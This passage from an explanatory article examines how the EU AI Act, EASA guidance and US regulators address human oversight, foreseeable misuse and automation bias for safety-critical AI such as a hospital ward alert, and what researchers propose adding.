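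The ward alert would probably count as a medical device, so the legal requirements for it would start in August 2028. But if even one unit of a model is lawfully on the market before then, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could buy an alert in 2030 that never had to meet them. If a nursing home then opened nearby, the change in patients might make the alert's advice worse, but the exemption would continue because the design had not changed.

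The European Commission can also limit specific duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, for medical devices and some other products if existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

For aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the Act works mainly through each sector's own law, which is supposed to include the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Those requirements leave out Article 26, which obliges deployers to assign trained people to supervise the system. This may matter little in aviation, where pilots have to train anyway, but a factory worker who supervises an AI-controlled machine may have less protection unless workplace safety law requires similar training.

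EASA published its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the Act's requirements. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, which it says may operate with the person remote or absent.

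### How far outside normal conditions?

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify the known or reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, and to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

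Article 15 clearly covers problems like a network failure or a late blood test for the ward alert. A new mother on a surgical ward is a harder case, because the developers never intended the alert for her. But they can foresee that a full maternity unit will send patients elsewhere, so using the alert on her could count as foreseeable misuse. The instructions must also list known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy, which gives the hospital much of an operating envelope.

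Whether the case of the man with pesticide poisoning was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes the risk. Anyone can foresee that some patient will have a cause that isn't on a list of five, but a provider could argue that nobody would foresee pesticide poisoning on a city ward. If authorities accept the narrower description, providers can leave most unfamiliar cases out of their tests. The broader one would require at least some tests with causes missing from the list.

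The Act also lets the provider choose the performance threshold, as long as it is appropriate to the intended purpose. A provider that sets a threshold only for average performance could meet it with an alert that does badly on 5% of patients. The instructions need to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

A system can be unsafe even when nothing has broken, so rules about faults don't cover every danger. Low sun can blind a working camera, for example. Car makers have a separate standard for each problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers driving functions that are unsafe without any fault. The ward alert has the second problem when it misjudges a new mother, because the software is working as its developers designed it to. Such standards are voluntary, but regulators often base binding rules on them.

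EASA's question is more direct than anything in the Act because it explicitly mentions abnormal and edge-case conditions. An applicant with results only from ordinary flights could not answer it well. But the question comes from a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and no authority has to ask it.

### Who tests the nurse with the alert?

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

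The EU AI Act arguably requires providers to test how well people oversee a system, for example by counting the errors nurses make when using an alert, although Article 14 doesn't say so explicitly. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. It is hard to see how a provider could show that people can oversee a system effectively without observing people doing it.

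A provider could also read the Act more leniently and check only that the manual describes the alert's limitations, the screen displays a warning about automation bias and the stop button works. An alert could pass that check and still mislead nurses as badly as the one in Morey and colleagues' experiment, where participants were free to disagree with the alert.

Dividing duties between the provider and the hospital makes it less likely that anyone will test the system and its supervisors together. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and the hospital has to supply those people, though Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources. A provider might test the alert on rested volunteers in a quiet room, and the hospital might assign well-qualified nurses to it. Both could claim to have complied even if nobody had tested the alert with one nurse and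 28 patients at 3 a.m.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometrics such as their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. The Act doesn't set how accurate these checks must be. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But two people comparing the same very similar faces are likely to make the same mistake, so the figure could be much closer to 20%.

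EASA's paper recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Its question about whether the human role is realistic would apply to assumptions like Boeing's about 737 MAX pilots. It also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is sensible if the checker works out the answer without seeing the tool's. The nursing experiment suggests that a person who sees the prediction first is not an independent check.

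### What counts as necessary training?

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Providers must supply information and, where appropriate, training. The Act doesn't specify whether this training must cover system failures.

A half-hour lecture on the alert's limits may not satisfy Article 14, because a nurse who has never seen the alert fail may be unable to notice "unexpected performance". The experiments support this concern, since warnings and classes alone left many of the Berlin students and Swedish drivers unprepared for a first failure.

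Article 4 sets a separate duty on general knowledge of AI, which applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of this knowledge. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The change may not reduce safety much, because there is little evidence that general courses help people catch a machine's mistakes. A duty to practise with failures would probably improve safety more, and a small company could limit the practice to the few people who supervise a risky system.

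If a hospital has reason to think that using the alert as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must also suspend the alert and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis alert in 2020, though no such law required it to. The duty should make other hospitals more willing to do the same, but only if they notice the problem.

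### American rules and the National Academies

In the United States, each sector has its own safety regulator: the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, NHTSA for cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. According to the National Academies, an aircraft maker generally has to involve the regulator early in developing a safety system, while NHTSA more often becomes involved near the end. A Biden administration executive order moved towards rules for AI across all sectors, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

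The National Academies note that AI tools that help to read scans or suggest diagnoses are already common, and that they advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. Many other safety-critical industries generally require developers to show instead, before anyone uses a safety system, that it is safe without human intervention. A regulator that accepts the medical arrangement is relying on the doctor or nurse to catch the AI's errors, so it needs evidence that they can.

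The study finds that governments have made meaningful progress on guidance for AI, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But it also finds that guidance alone can't meet the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems. It calls for new standards, regulations and testing methods, and for general AI standards that fit with those of each industry. It warns that existing techniques may not be enough when machine learning becomes part of a safety system.

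The committee behind the study wants regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and more on manufacturers demonstrating safety before broad use. It compares this with medical research, where a review board must approve an experiment on people before it starts and check it again as it develops. For the ward alert, a board could ask to see the plan for unfamiliar patients before any nurse receives an alert. The NHTSA investigation of Tesla is an example of the current approach, since the agency is asking how the system detects glare and fog only after crashes.

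Most sectors already require new tests or certification when a manufacturer changes a safety system. The National Academies suggest that these rules may also have to cover regular model updates and expected changes in the operating environment. Covering changes in the environment would close a gap in the European exemption, because using the system in a new nursing home could then trigger a review even if the software stayed the same.

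### Do the rules ignore how AI changes people's decisions?

Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 and the NIST framework call for human oversight but do not address how AI affects the decisions of the people who provide it. The rules treat the person as a safeguard added to the machine. In the nursing experiment, however, the algorithm's prediction changed people's decisions, so their unaided skill did not indicate how well they would oversee the algorithm.

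The researchers also give a practical reason to worry about vague rules. Every AI tool they tested had looked impressive by itself, which put the organisations under considerable pressure to start using it. That pressure gives an organisation a strong reason to prefer the lenient reading of Article 14.

A defender of the Act can reply that the criticism is too broad, because Article 14 explicitly names automation bias, one way in which AI changes decisions, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that mention. The defender can also argue that a law covering everything from recruitment software to medical devices can't prescribe one experiment, so it has to require effective oversight and leave the method to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily.

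Harmonised standards are written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard for Article 14 could therefore make joint testing normal practice without any change to the Act. It could require a minimum number of participants, a mix of right and wrong advice, and separate results for unfamiliar cases.

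This is a good reply, but it depends on standards that are late, and their delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for a system's accuracy and robustness, while Article 14 contains no such instruction for human oversight. Standards writers could fill this gap, or they could settle for a list of features that the screen must have. The finished standard can be judged partly by whether a provider can pass without ever giving a test participant wrong advice.

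The Act also requires only that people can "remain aware" of automation bias, not that they can resist it. A nurse may know about the bias and still misjudge a patient.

### What researchers would add

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework for human oversight partly in response to Article 14. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Under their framework, effective oversight requires supervisors with suitable knowledge, skills and motivation; technology that is reliable and shows its uncertainty and failures; and an organisation that provides time, resources and a clear division of responsibility.

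They also propose at least three layers of oversight, so that the person at the screen isn't expected to catch everything. A nurse on the ward would correct individual errors as they happened. A specialist would review results from many patients over weeks, and could have the model retrained if it had drifted. A compliance officer would enforce the legal and contractual requirements. Such a specialist could have found the sepsis model's poor accuracy, which its users had missed.

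The framework is a proposal that grew out of a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, including law and psychology, who acknowledge that nobody yet fully understands the conditions for effective oversight. The Act already contains parts of the second layer, since it requires deployers to monitor the system and providers to collect data after sale. It is less strict about supervisors' time. A hospital must give them the "necessary support", but the Act sets no limit on how many patients or alerts one person may have to watch.

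*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own actions (for example, she must not be exhausted) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 26 clearly covers the first two by requiring authority, competence and training. Its reference to support may cover exhaustion, but the article does not mention motivation.

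Faas and colleagues' workshops suggest why motivation matters. The researchers told participants that university rules required a person to oversee an AI that graded student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Someone who did this every week could easily start approving grades without reading the answers, and the university would still formally have a human overseer.
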